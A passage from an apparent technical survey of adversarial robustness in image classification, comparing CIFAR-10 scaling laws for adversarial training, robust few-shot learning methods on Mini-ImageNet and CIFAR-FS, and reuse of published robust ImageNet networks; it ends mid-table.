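None of these shortcuts reduces the number of images a robust classifier needs. Schmidt and colleagues' bounds would hold even if the attack took no compute. If Bartoldson's team had used a one-step attack, they would have needed about a fifth as many passes per image, but someone would still have had to generate the 300 million images.

For an organisation with very little data, the attack may not take much computation. Wong and colleagues' seven-step training took 17.5 minutes for ten epochs on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. At that speed, ten epochs on 500 images of the same size would take about ten seconds. Even at 224 by 224 pixels, where each image takes roughly 49 times as much computation, they would take less than ten minutes. The organisation could run far more epochs, but the network would still have only 500 images to learn from.

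## How far would more data and compute take robustness?

Two research groups trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks to estimate how much robustness could improve with far more data and compute. Each group fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to the resources used in training, and extrapolated it to amounts that nobody had tried. The two laws describe the training methods of 2023 and early 2024, and some later results allow a partial check. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are for perturbations of up to 8/255.

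### Accuracy as a power of compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks, which took more than ten thousand hours of GPU time. All were WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters, or weights. The team tried plain PGD training and TRADES, one to ten attack steps, and 100 or 400 passes through the data. Some networks also had a million generated images to learn from. The researchers then divided the range of compute into 19 bands, picked the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted this formula:

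$$\text{accuracy} = C \times F^{\,0.01}$$

Here $F$ is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the whole training run and $C$ is a constant. Because the exponent is 0.01, doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by only $2^{0.01} \approx 1.007$, which lifts 70% to about 70.5%, but it nearly doubles electricity use. Raising accuracy from 70% to 77%, a factor of 1.1, takes $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as much compute.

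The figure of 13,800 is very rough because the published exponent has only two decimal places. If the true exponent is 0.015, the same gain takes about 575 times the compute, and if it is 0.005, it takes 190 million times.

The exponent is also based on little data. The runs covered a hundredfold range of compute, and over that range an exponent of 0.01 means a rise from, say, 57.3% to 60%. Chance differences between runs could hide a trend that small, and Debenedetti and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat runs and measure those differences.

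Their best network reached only 60.1%, when the record was 71%. They had followed a recipe from Gowal's group with a published accuracy of 63.6%, but their version reached 59.9%, and they could not find the reason despite careful checking. They suspect that the best methods depend on small details of the training setup. Applying their exponent to a network that starts at 70% therefore assumes that better training programs improve at the same rate as theirs.

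How a team spends its compute also matters. Without generated images, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of loss and on weight averaging during training. With a million generated images, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more. Accuracy also rose faster with compute when the training set included generated images, which suggests that the overall exponent understates how much compute helps when there is enough data.

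### Adding the number and quality of images

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the number of images much more widely. They made 238 training runs with WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters, and the runs behind their scaling laws used 5 to 100 million generated images. The network saw almost every image just once, so longer runs always used more data. Every run used TRADES with a ten-step attack.

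The images came from seven versions of three generators. The team measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a pre-trained network extracts from generated and real images. It is zero when the averages and spreads of those features match, so lower is better. The worst version had an FID of 35.5 and the best 1.65. A serious weakness of FID is that a generator that copied the real images would also score close to zero.

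Their main formula predicts a network's loss on attacked test images from its number of parameters $N$, the number of training images $D$ and the FID of those images:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that only better images can lower. To convert the loss into accuracy, the team fitted a straight line to its results:

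$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

This is accuracy under forty-step PGD, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. With the published constants, the formula gives:

| Training setup | Network term | Image term | Floor | Predicted accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million parameters, 100 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.061 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 71.0% |
| The same with ten times the parameters | 0.035 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 72.9% |
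| The same with ten times the images | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.561 | 74.3% |
| The same with an FID of 0 | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.480 | 74.5% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

Perfect images would help about as much as ten times the number of images from the best generator. The formula's image term is higher for perfect images, which means that adding good images improves robustness more than adding poor ones. At 100 million images, the lower floor for perfect images outweighs their higher image term. Below about two million images, the formula would wrongly rank the poorer images above the perfect ones, but the smallest runs used five million.

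The formula works well within the range of the experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it to runs with four of the seven generator versions, and it accurately predicted the losses for two others. It failed for the seventh, which produced the worst images, so they fitted a second, more complicated formula that covers all seven.

### Why the compute adds up so quickly

The team found that total training compute is very nearly

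$$F \approx 7{,}822 \times N \times D.$$

Training a network of 316 million parameters on 100 million images therefore takes about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. For language models, the usual factor is 6 instead of 7,822, with $D$ counting word fragments instead of images. The 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter, times three because an ordinary training step takes as much computation as three forward passes.

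A ten-step attack raises the number of passes from three to 27. The rest of the difference comes from the network's design. A WideResNet applies each weight at every position on a grid of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 or 8 by 8, so it uses each weight 1,024, 256 or 64 times per image. Most of the weights belong to the smallest grid, and the average is about 145 uses. At two operations per use, each pass takes roughly 290 FLOP per weight, so 27 passes take about 7,800.

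### Balancing the network and the dataset

For any amount of compute, a team can train a large network on fewer images or a small one on more. Bartoldson and colleagues found that with good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be roughly three times as large. With the worst images, more data helps less, so the network should be 5.4 times as large and the dataset 1.9 times as large.

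Their analysis showed that the record network of the time, a 267-million-parameter WideResNet-70-16 from Wang's group, was too large for the compute used to train it. They trained a 79-million-parameter network with the same compute, which let them train on more than three times as many images. It reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. A network half the optimal size can reach the same predicted loss with about 10% more training compute. This is often worthwhile because a smaller network takes less compute each time it is used.

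With a larger budget of about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, the team trained a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples. The samples included one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. There were 300 million distinct generated images, some of which the network saw twice. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point above the estimate from the loss formula. Another network, trained only on generated images with no repeats, still reached 71.7%.

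### The ceiling and the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP

The last row of the table is the ceiling near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report for a hypothetical generator with an FID of zero. The same formula levels off at about 84% with the best generator they had. Their second formula gives a ceiling of about 87% for the hypothetical generator. All of these figures assume that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds far beyond the networks used to fit it.

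They estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ FLOP even with unlimited perfect images. 25,000 of the best GPUs of the time would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation. Under their formula, the best use of that compute is to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images, which would still reach only 88.7%, just short of the ceiling.

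The estimate is high largely because the target is close to the ceiling, where the curve is almost flat. The same formula gives about $10^{28}$ FLOP for 88% and $3 \times 10^{24}$ for 85%, so a small error in the ceiling would change the estimate greatly. A more useful estimate is that reaching 80% with the best available generator would take roughly $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the compute of the record run. This is still a long extrapolation, but it supports the team's view that further progress needs better methods, not just more compute.

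### Attacked images that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from test images that are impossible to classify correctly after an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image and marked their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the original. GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret images, labelled only the attacked versions.

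On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44%. If people also labelled all 7,371 other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning that they no longer looked like the class in their label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. For example, one image of a horse now looked like a dog. The rest were too unclear to recognise. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

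A budget of 8/255 is therefore too large for some CIFAR-10 images, because it lets the attacker change the correct answer. Human vision is also weaker evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust at this budget, since an attack on a robust network often has to change what the picture shows. A similar problem occurs in training, where the team found that the ten-step attack had turned one image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog that was still labelled "horse".

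That invalid images exist is not in serious doubt, since anyone can look at them. The figure of 90% is much less certain:

- Three people is a very small group, and all of them belonged to the team whose formula the study was meant to check.
- Every person did at least 21 points worse on the attacked images than on the originals, and the average drop was about 25 points. People therefore mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals as well. That accounts for about three of the 9.5 points of human error, so the attack is not responsible for all of it.
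- The estimate assumes that people make no mistakes on the 7,371 images that nobody showed them, which makes it too high.
- The attack targeted one network. An attack on a different network would produce different images, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

The close match between 89.8% for the formula and 90.5% for people is partly luck, because the formula's ceiling drops by three points with the team's other equation and by six with real generated images. Still, the study makes it plausible that no classifier could score 100% on this test, and that part of the gap between current networks and a perfect score comes from the test itself.

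### Why the two laws disagree

| | Debenedetti and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 36 to 266 million | 6 to 316 million |
| Generated images | None or 1 million | 5 to 100 million |
| Image quality | One generator | Seven versions of three generators |
| Loss and attack steps | Varied | Fixed |
| Predicted measure | AutoAttack accuracy | Loss, converted to PGD accuracy |
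| Ceiling | None | About 90% with perfect images |

Much of the extra compute in Debenedetti's study went into more attack steps or more passes through the same images, whereas in Bartoldson's it went into larger networks and new images. Near the budget of the earlier record, Bartoldson's formula predicts a gain of about one point for each doubling of compute, twice the gain predicted by Debenedetti's.

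The record run gives a rough test of the first law. It used about seven times as much compute as Wang's group to raise the result from 70.7% to 73.7%. The law predicts 66 times as much with an exponent of 0.01, and 16 times with 0.015. Part of the improvement came from a better balance between network and data, but the law still seems to overestimate the compute needed by a team that can keep adding images.

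The first law has the opposite problem at high accuracies. It is a power law with no ceiling, so with enough compute it predicts an accuracy above 100%. It is best read as a summary of one set of experiments over a narrow range.

### Other network designs

Both studies used only WideResNets. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Its ViT-B/2 has a third as many parameters as the WideResNet-70-16 and needs 56% as much computation per forward pass. After the same number of training passes, the ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the WideResNet.

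A larger transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 72.2% after 2,000 passes and 75.0% after 10,000. Bartoldson's formula predicts a gain of about 2.5 points from five times as many images, close to the actual gain of 2.8. Tripling the training length of the smaller transformer added 1.2 points, less than the 1.8 the formula predicts. The comparison is loose because Wu and colleagues repeated their generated images during long runs. Still, it suggests that a transformer can start from a higher accuracy and improve at about the same slow rate.

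Transformers also depend heavily on the generated images. In a shorter experiment, the smaller transformer reached 56.9% robust accuracy under PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10, 62.6% when a tenth of its training images were generated, and 73.8% when nine tenths were.

The record has moved little since then, and stood at 75.3% in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. This fits the prediction of slow progress but does not test the ceiling, which is still about 15 points away. The largest run by Wu and colleagues processed about 500 million images, the same number as Bartoldson's best run.

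### Larger images and other kinds of change

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and neither scaling law covers full-size photographs. The best evidence for those comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AdvXL, a method for training very large transformers on web images. (This is a different team from the Wang group behind the CIFAR-10 results.) They trained a transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned web images. Earlier robust models had at most about 200 million parameters. The new model reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous best.

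The gain is much larger than any that more compute has recently brought on CIFAR-10. The web images were real, varied photographs, whereas the CIFAR-10 generators were trained on only 50,000 images. The larger model also resisted attacks it had not been trained against. Its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was about 14 points higher than that of any earlier model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, more generated images and a larger network had not brought this benefit.

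The record model's result doesn't separate the effects of the network, the data and the training schedule, because all three changed together. In smaller tests of the schedule, training mostly on 112 by 112 pixel images instead of 224 by 224 cut compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy under PGD by only two points, provided that a short final stage used full-size images. Without that final stage, robust accuracy fell by another 13 points.

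Network design also affects robustness on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes, such as replacing the layer that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers, made a significant difference. A scaling law fitted to one design may therefore mispredict the accuracy of another, even if the general trend is similar.

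A newer scaling law covers far more data, but for attacks that have no perturbation budget and cannot use the model's gradients. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks altered ImageNet pictures with visible patterns, blur, noise and changes of style. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the share of successful attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4.

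By this fit, going from the smallest dataset to the largest reduces the success rate only from about 36% to 23%. The effects of data and model size are also hard to separate, because the models trained on more data tended to be larger. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of the one used for the next most robust models from another family. That agrees with Bartoldson's finding that data quality matters as well as quantity, but it cannot confirm or refute a ceiling on robustness to attacks within a fixed budget.

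No one has yet established where such a ceiling would be for ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet pictures fooled people, especially when the attack targeted a robust network. Some attacked ImageNet pictures are therefore probably invalid too, but the share at the usual budget of 4/255 is unknown.

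## Can few-shot learning produce a robust classifier?

Goldblum and colleagues found that ordinary few-shot learners have no resistance to attack. Researchers have since raised robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet to about 50% against perturbations of up to 8/255, but only with backbones already adversarially trained on tens of thousands of images of other classes.

Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes, each with 600 images of 84 by 84 pixels. Researchers train on 64 classes, called the base classes, use 16 to choose settings, and draw the test tasks from the other 20. Each task is a choice between five classes. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 20%, with or without an attack, so a robust accuracy near 20% is no better than guessing.

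### Why the new images are not enough

The remedy requiring the least compute would be to adversarially train an ordinary backbone on the support images alone, since attacking 25 images takes almost no time. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with MAML, a meta-learning method that adjusts every weight in the network for each new task. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 32.5%. With one image per class, robust accuracy reached only 0.20%.

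Many few-shot methods freeze the backbone and fit only the small classifier on top, called the head. If the backbone is ordinary, no choice of head can make the classifier robust. If an attacker can alter a picture of a cat until its features match those of a typical dog, any head that labels dogs correctly will also label the altered cat as a dog. MetaOptNet, another few-shot method, uses a support vector machine as its head, which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the support images. Its robust accuracy was still zero.

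MAML can change the backbone, so in principle it could repair the features. But Schmidt and colleagues' network, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, was still about 40 points less accurate on attacked test images than on clean ones, and 25 images contain far less information about how a class looks under attack. The same fine-tuning did better on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, raising robust accuracy from 82.3% to 87.9%. But Omniglot, like MNIST, consists of simple black-and-white drawings, and results on these are a poor guide to results on photographs.

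### Adversarial querying

Robustness therefore has to be in the backbone before the new classes arrive. Goldblum and colleagues' method, adversarial querying, puts it there by adding an attack to meta-learning. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program samples a task from the base classes, with a few support images and some separate query images for each class.
2. It adapts the network to the unaltered support images. In R2-D2, a well-known few-shot method, this means fitting only the head, by ridge regression, which has an exact solution.
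3. It runs PGD on the query images against the adapted network.
4. It computes the loss on the attacked query images, works back through the adaptation in step 2, and updates the base network so that the next adapted network will withstand attacks better.

In symbols, the program looks for base weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(A(\theta,S),\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\right]$$

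where $S$ is a set of support images and $A(\theta,S)$ is the network after adapting to them. The rest is the usual adversarial training objective, with a query image $x$, its label $y$ and a permitted change $\delta$. The average runs over tasks as well as images.

Only the query images are attacked during training because they represent the pictures that the finished classifier will process. The organisation supplies the support images, while the attacker alters pictures submitted later. Attacking both sets would also double the number of attacks in training and slow adaptation to each new task.

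Attacking the support images as well as the query images during training doesn't seem to help. With MAML on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, Goldblum and colleagues got 23.1% robust accuracy by attacking only the query images and 22.6% by attacking both. On Omniglot, attacking both was 18 points worse, though adversarial fine-tuning on each new task brought it roughly level.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, reached the same conclusion with a variant called R-MAML, which trains on both clean and attacked query images. On 1-shot tasks, ordinary fine-tuning of their robust network gave 22.9% robust accuracy and adversarial fine-tuning gave 23.5%. They trained with an attack budget of only 2/255, so these figures are not comparable with those at 8/255. Still, the small difference between the two methods means that an organisation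 with a robust backbone does not have to generate attacks on its new images, which helps if it is small.

### How robust are the resulting classifiers?

Goldblum and colleagues compared four approaches on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (twenty-step PGD, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R2-D2 | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| ADML | 47.8% | 18.5% |
| Adversarially trained backbone with R2-D2 head | 39.1% | 25.3% |
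| R2-D2 with adversarial querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |

Adversarial querying did best under attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. With one image per class, it reached 37.9% clean and 20.6% robust accuracy, so under attack it was barely better than always giving the same answer. On CIFAR-FS, which is easier, it reached 69.3% clean and 44.8% robust accuracy with five images per class, and 52.4% and 32.3% with one.

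*Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced ADML, the earliest of the robust methods. ADML adapts one copy of the network to attacked support images and tests it on clean query images, and does the reverse with another copy. It trains the base network to be a good starting point for both. In the paper's own 1-shot tests, attacking the support images, the query images or both cut MAML's accuracy from 48.5% to around 30%, but ADML's only from 48.0% to between 40% and 43%. Both training and testing used the one-step FGSM attack. Under PGD at 8/255, ADML's accuracy fell below 20%.

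The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to ADML, which is a version of MAML, an older method than R2-D2. When Goldblum and colleagues applied adversarial querying to MAML, robust accuracy was 23.1%, still higher than ADML's, but clean accuracy was 33.5%, 14 points lower than ADML's. Part of R2-D2's advantage over ADML in the table therefore comes from R2-D2's head.

Two of their other experiments also suggest that the head affects robustness. Restricting MAML to retraining only its last layer for each task raised robust accuracy from 23.1% to 25.2% and clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1%. They then tried different heads on the R2-D2 backbone, training each with adversarial querying. Robust accuracy was 31.5% with ridge regression, 28.4% with a head that compares each image with the average of each class, and 24.7% with a support vector machine. Nobody has a good explanation for this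 order. In ordinary few-shot learning, the ridge regression and support vector heads perform almost identically on this backbone.

Replacing the loss with TRADES helped little. The best setting reached 32.3% robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by six points, and weighting robustness more heavily made both much worse.

Adversarial querying increases training time by a smaller factor than one might expect, because adapting to each task already takes time. On four consumer GPUs, training R2-D2 for 60 epochs took about 11 hours with adversarial querying and four without it. MetaOptNet, which has a slower head, took about 93 hours with it and 20 without it.

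### A simple transfer method

Goldblum and colleagues used no meta-learning for the third row of the table. They trained a backbone on all the base classes at once, with standard adversarial training, and then fitted a head to each new task. This method performed poorly, so they concluded that few-shot learning needs its own robust methods.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, reached the opposite conclusion with a very similar method. They trained on the base classes with seven-step PGD, kept a running average of the backbone's weights, and froze the averaged backbone. For the new classes, they tried an ordinary linear head and a classifier they call calibrated nearest centroid.

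A nearest-centroid head represents each class by the average features of its support images and picks the class whose average points in the most similar direction to the new image. With a single support image, the average is that image, oddities included. Subramanya and Pirsiavash therefore pull it towards the most similar base classes. If $z$ is the feature list of a support image and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of the two nearest base classes, the centre is

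$$\mu = \frac{z+\mu_1+\mu_2}{3}.$$

With five support images, the program computes a centre for each image and averages the five centres. Base classes contribute two thirds of the weight in either case.

The table gives robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet under the attack and budget that Goldblum's group used. The ResNet-12 row comes from *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer*, a workshop version of the work.

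| Backbone | Adversarial querying | Transfer, linear head | Transfer, calibrated centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12 | 35.6% | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 32.2% | 30.6% | 33.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 33.6% | 32.3% | 35.4% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 33.6% | 30.5% | 36.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.8% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 16.7% | 27.1% | 33.9% |

Transfer with calibrated centroids scores highest in every row, but usually by only one to three points. The large gaps on the two DenseNets are weak evidence for transfer, because adversarial querying scored below 20% there and its training had presumably failed. Subramanya and Pirsiavash report that meta-learning with PGD was hard to scale up, but it wasn't much slower overall, taking around 100 hours on WideResNet-28-10 compared with 90 for transfer.

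With a linear head, transfer did slightly worse than adversarial querying on the other four backbones, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

### Why the two groups disagree

The attack cannot explain the difference, since both groups used twenty-step PGD at 8/255. Most of it comes from weight averaging and the head. On ResNet-18, Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured what each contributes at five shots:

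| Weight averaging | Head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Linear | 59.3% | 28.0% |
| No | Calibrated centroids | 58.2% | 30.4% |
| Yes | Linear | 61.4% | 30.6% |
| Yes | Calibrated centroids | 61.3% | 33.4% |

Without either addition, transfer reached 28.0%, four points less than adversarial querying on the same backbone, which agrees with the results from Goldblum's group. Each addition adds about two and a half points, and together they put transfer ahead. Subramanya and Pirsiavash describe weight averaging only as part of their own method. Adversarial querying might well gain from it too, and the two methods would then perform nearly equally.

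The choice of head can also reduce the backbone's robustness. Distribution calibration, an earlier method, generates extra feature vectors for each new class and fits the head to them. On the averaged backbone, its 5-shot robust accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 30.6% for the linear head. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that fitting a head to so many generated clean examples produces decision boundaries that attacks can easily cross. Attacking the support images while fitting the linear head didn't help here either, and lowered 1-shot robust accuracy by about half a percentage point.

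How well each group trained its transfer backbone matters even more. Dong, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations* (2022), include plain adversarial training on the base classes as a starting point for their own method. That gives three independent attempts at nearly the same recipe, all on ResNet-12 and all under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, with 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks:

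| Group | Head used for transfer | Transfer, clean | Transfer, robust | Adversarial querying, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Support vector machine | 50.2% | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | Linear, with weight averaging | 65.8% | 35.3% | 35.6% |
| Dong and colleagues | Class averages | 60.7% | 47.4% | 30.8% |

The groups' results differ by about seven points for adversarial querying and 25 for transfer. Goldblum and colleagues write that they did not search for good training settings, which could easily leave a backbone undertrained. In their tests, the transferred R2-D2 backbone dropped from 25.3% to 19.8% when PGD could start from 20 random points, while the adversarially queried one lost only about a point.

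The gap between 35% and 47% is harder to explain. Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained for 250 epochs, while Dong's group trained for 100 and cut the learning rate twice. Robust overfitting could therefore have lowered the accuracy of the longer run, and the heads also differ. Neither seems enough to explain 12 points, so I would be wary of comparing results across these papers and rely on comparisons within each one.

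The best of those is in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024), which trained the same backbones both by meta-learning on tasks and by classifying all the base classes at once. Both methods used the same kind of loss, similar to TRADES, and were tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, a ResNet-18 trained on all classes at once had higher robust accuracy than a meta-learned one (48.8% against 45.7%) but lower clean accuracy (66.2% against 68.6%). The same was true of a larger ResNet-34, with 53.6% against 49.9% robust and 69.9% against 72.4% clean. This supports Subramanya and Pirsiavash, at least on the point that a robust few-shot classifier doesn't need meta-learning.

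Transfer also has the practical advantage that the backbone can come from any method for robust training on a large dataset. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried interval bound propagation, which trains networks so that a program can prove their robustness. Their classifier reached 37.7% clean accuracy and 23.3% certified robust accuracy at 8/255 on 1-shot CIFAR-FS. A few-shot classifier can therefore be certified, though the accuracy guaranteed here is little better than guessing.

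### The methods of Dong and colleagues

The 2022 method adds three components to plain adversarial training on the base classes. An auxiliary classifier predicts from an image's features whether the image was attacked, which trains the backbone to keep that information. A weighting scheme gives more influence to training images whose attacks succeed quickly or raise the loss a lot. A small network, the feature purifier, learns to turn the features of an attacked image back into those of the original, and it stays in place after training. The attacks in the tests also targeted the purifier, as a proper test requires.

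Together, the components raised 5-shot accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 47.4% to 50.7% under PGD attack and from 60.7% to 64.6% on clean images. This is a useful gain, but the version without them already had most of the 20-point lead over adversarial querying.

The 2024 method, called RESISTANCE, combines the two styles of training. One network learns from few-shot tasks and another of the same design learns to tell all the base classes apart. After every training step, the program moves a merged network slightly towards the average of the two:

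$$\theta_{\text{merged}} \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_{\text{merged}} + 0.01\cdot\frac{\theta_{\text{tasks}}+\theta_{\text{classes}}}{2}$$

From the fortieth epoch, the program regularly feeds the merged weights back into both networks so that they don't drift apart. Attacks on images of the same class start from a shared perturbation that disrupts all the networks, and the program slows the learning of whichever network is currently more robust. For a new task, it keeps only the merged network and fits a logistic regression head to the support images.

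Dong and colleagues tested all the main methods with AutoAttack at 8/255, which makes this the most demanding comparison available. These are the 5-shot results on Mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-12:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 64.5% | 25.7% |
| R-MAML | 62.8% | 36.1% |
| The 2022 method | 64.6% | 47.6% |
| RESISTANCE | 68.8% | 50.5% |

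At one shot, RESISTANCE reached 50.3% clean and 33.7% robust accuracy. It did better on CIFAR-FS, with 74.8% clean and 58.8% robust accuracy at five shots. Merging two networks trained in the same style gave at most 51.2% robust accuracy there, so the gain seems to come at least partly from combining different styles, not just from training two networks.

Switching from a multi-step attack to a one-step attack cut training time from 16.9 hours to 5.3 hours and hardly changed 5-shot robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet (50.4%).

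These scores, including those for rival methods, come from the paper's own tests, which give adversarial querying a lower score than Subramanya and Pirsiavash's tests do. Because the paper used AutoAttack, weak attacks are unlikely to explain the high scores. Still, an independent replication would now be more useful than a new method that scores a few points higher.

*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) claims still greater robustness, for a few-shot network that withstands perturbations up to ε = 0.30. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 76/255, more than nine times the usual budget for colour images. RESISTANCE had dropped to 44.1% at 12/255. A claim as large as ANROT-HELANet's needs testing with AutoAttack, or an attack designed for the network, before it can be relied on.

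Other recent work adapts large models trained on images and captions together, by tuning a short prompt on a few images per class. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tunes on 16 images per class and reports an average robust accuracy across 11 datasets of 41.8% for the classes used in tuning, but 26.3% for new classes. In *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), a combined score rises from 20.0% with one image per class to 30.1% with 16, so the number of images still matters a good deal even when the pretrained model is very large.

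### The 38,400 images behind a 5-shot result

The backbone learns from the 64 base classes of Mini-ImageNet, which contain 64 × 600 = 38,400 labelled images, about three quarters as many as the CIFAR-10 training set. That is 1,536 times the 25 support images in a 5-shot task. The 16 classes used to choose settings contain another 9,600 images.

"5-shot" refers only to the amount of data for the new task. All the base images still go through adversarial training, and Subramanya and Pirsiavash's 250 epochs require 9.6 million attacks, totaling 67 million attack steps, before the first new class appears.

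Many users can share a backbone once someone has trained it. Adding a class with calibrated centroids then takes a handful of forward passes and some averaging, and no attacks. This saves an organisation data and computation if it can get a suitable backbone from someone else. If it has to train its own, it still needs the base images and the computing power to attack them.

### How similar do the new classes have to be?

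Shared backbones are useful only if their robustness carries over to the new classes, which depends heavily on the classes. The clearest evidence comes from FC100 and CIFAR-FS, two tests built from the same CIFAR-100 images. FC100 draws its training and test classes from different broad groups, while CIFAR-FS allows related classes on both sides. RESISTANCE had 58.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 5-shot CIFAR-FS but 34.7% on FC100. Its clean accuracy fell by about as much, from 74.8% to 51.7%.

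Similarity between base and test classes can even make up for a small number of base images. Subramanya and Pirsiavash also tested on CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained on 100 species, or roughly 5,900 photographs, and tested on 50 others. With a ResNet-18 and five images per species, calibrated centroids reached 71.5% clean and 44.3% robust accuracy. The same method reached only 61.3% and 33.4% on Mini-ImageNet, which has more than six times as many base images. A backbone trained only on birds has learned features that suit other birds, even though telling bird species apart seems harder than telling a dog from a guitar.

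More base images can also help. On TieredImageNet, a larger subset of ImageNet with 351 base classes, the same method reached 68.5% and 44.6%. At ImageNet's usual 1,300 or so images per class, those classes contain about 450,000 images. That is about 75 times as many as for the birds, but the robust accuracy was almost the same. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but an organisation with a few thousand labelled images from its own field may be better placed than the figure of 38,400 suggests.

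A few-shot classifier loses robustness when it moves to another dataset, even if both datasets contain everyday objects. At five shots, RESISTANCE lost more than eight points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-FS when its base classes came from Mini-ImageNet, ending at 50.3%. In the other direction, it lost more than 15 points and ended at 35.0%. Adversarial querying did much worse in that second test, with 56.9% clean accuracy but only 14.2% under AutoAttack. Good clean accuracy on a new kind of image therefore doesn't show that the classifier is still robust. X-rays look much less like Mini-ImageNet photographs than CIFAR pictures do, so a clinic should expect a larger loss and would have to measure it on its own images.

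## Can a small organisation adapt a robust model that someone else has trained?

Several groups publish the weights of their robust networks, so a small organisation can start from adversarial training that someone else has paid for. RobustBench hosts many such networks, and ARES is another public source. Reznik and colleagues took two ImageNet networks from each and confirmed their accuracies on 1,000 test images:

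| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
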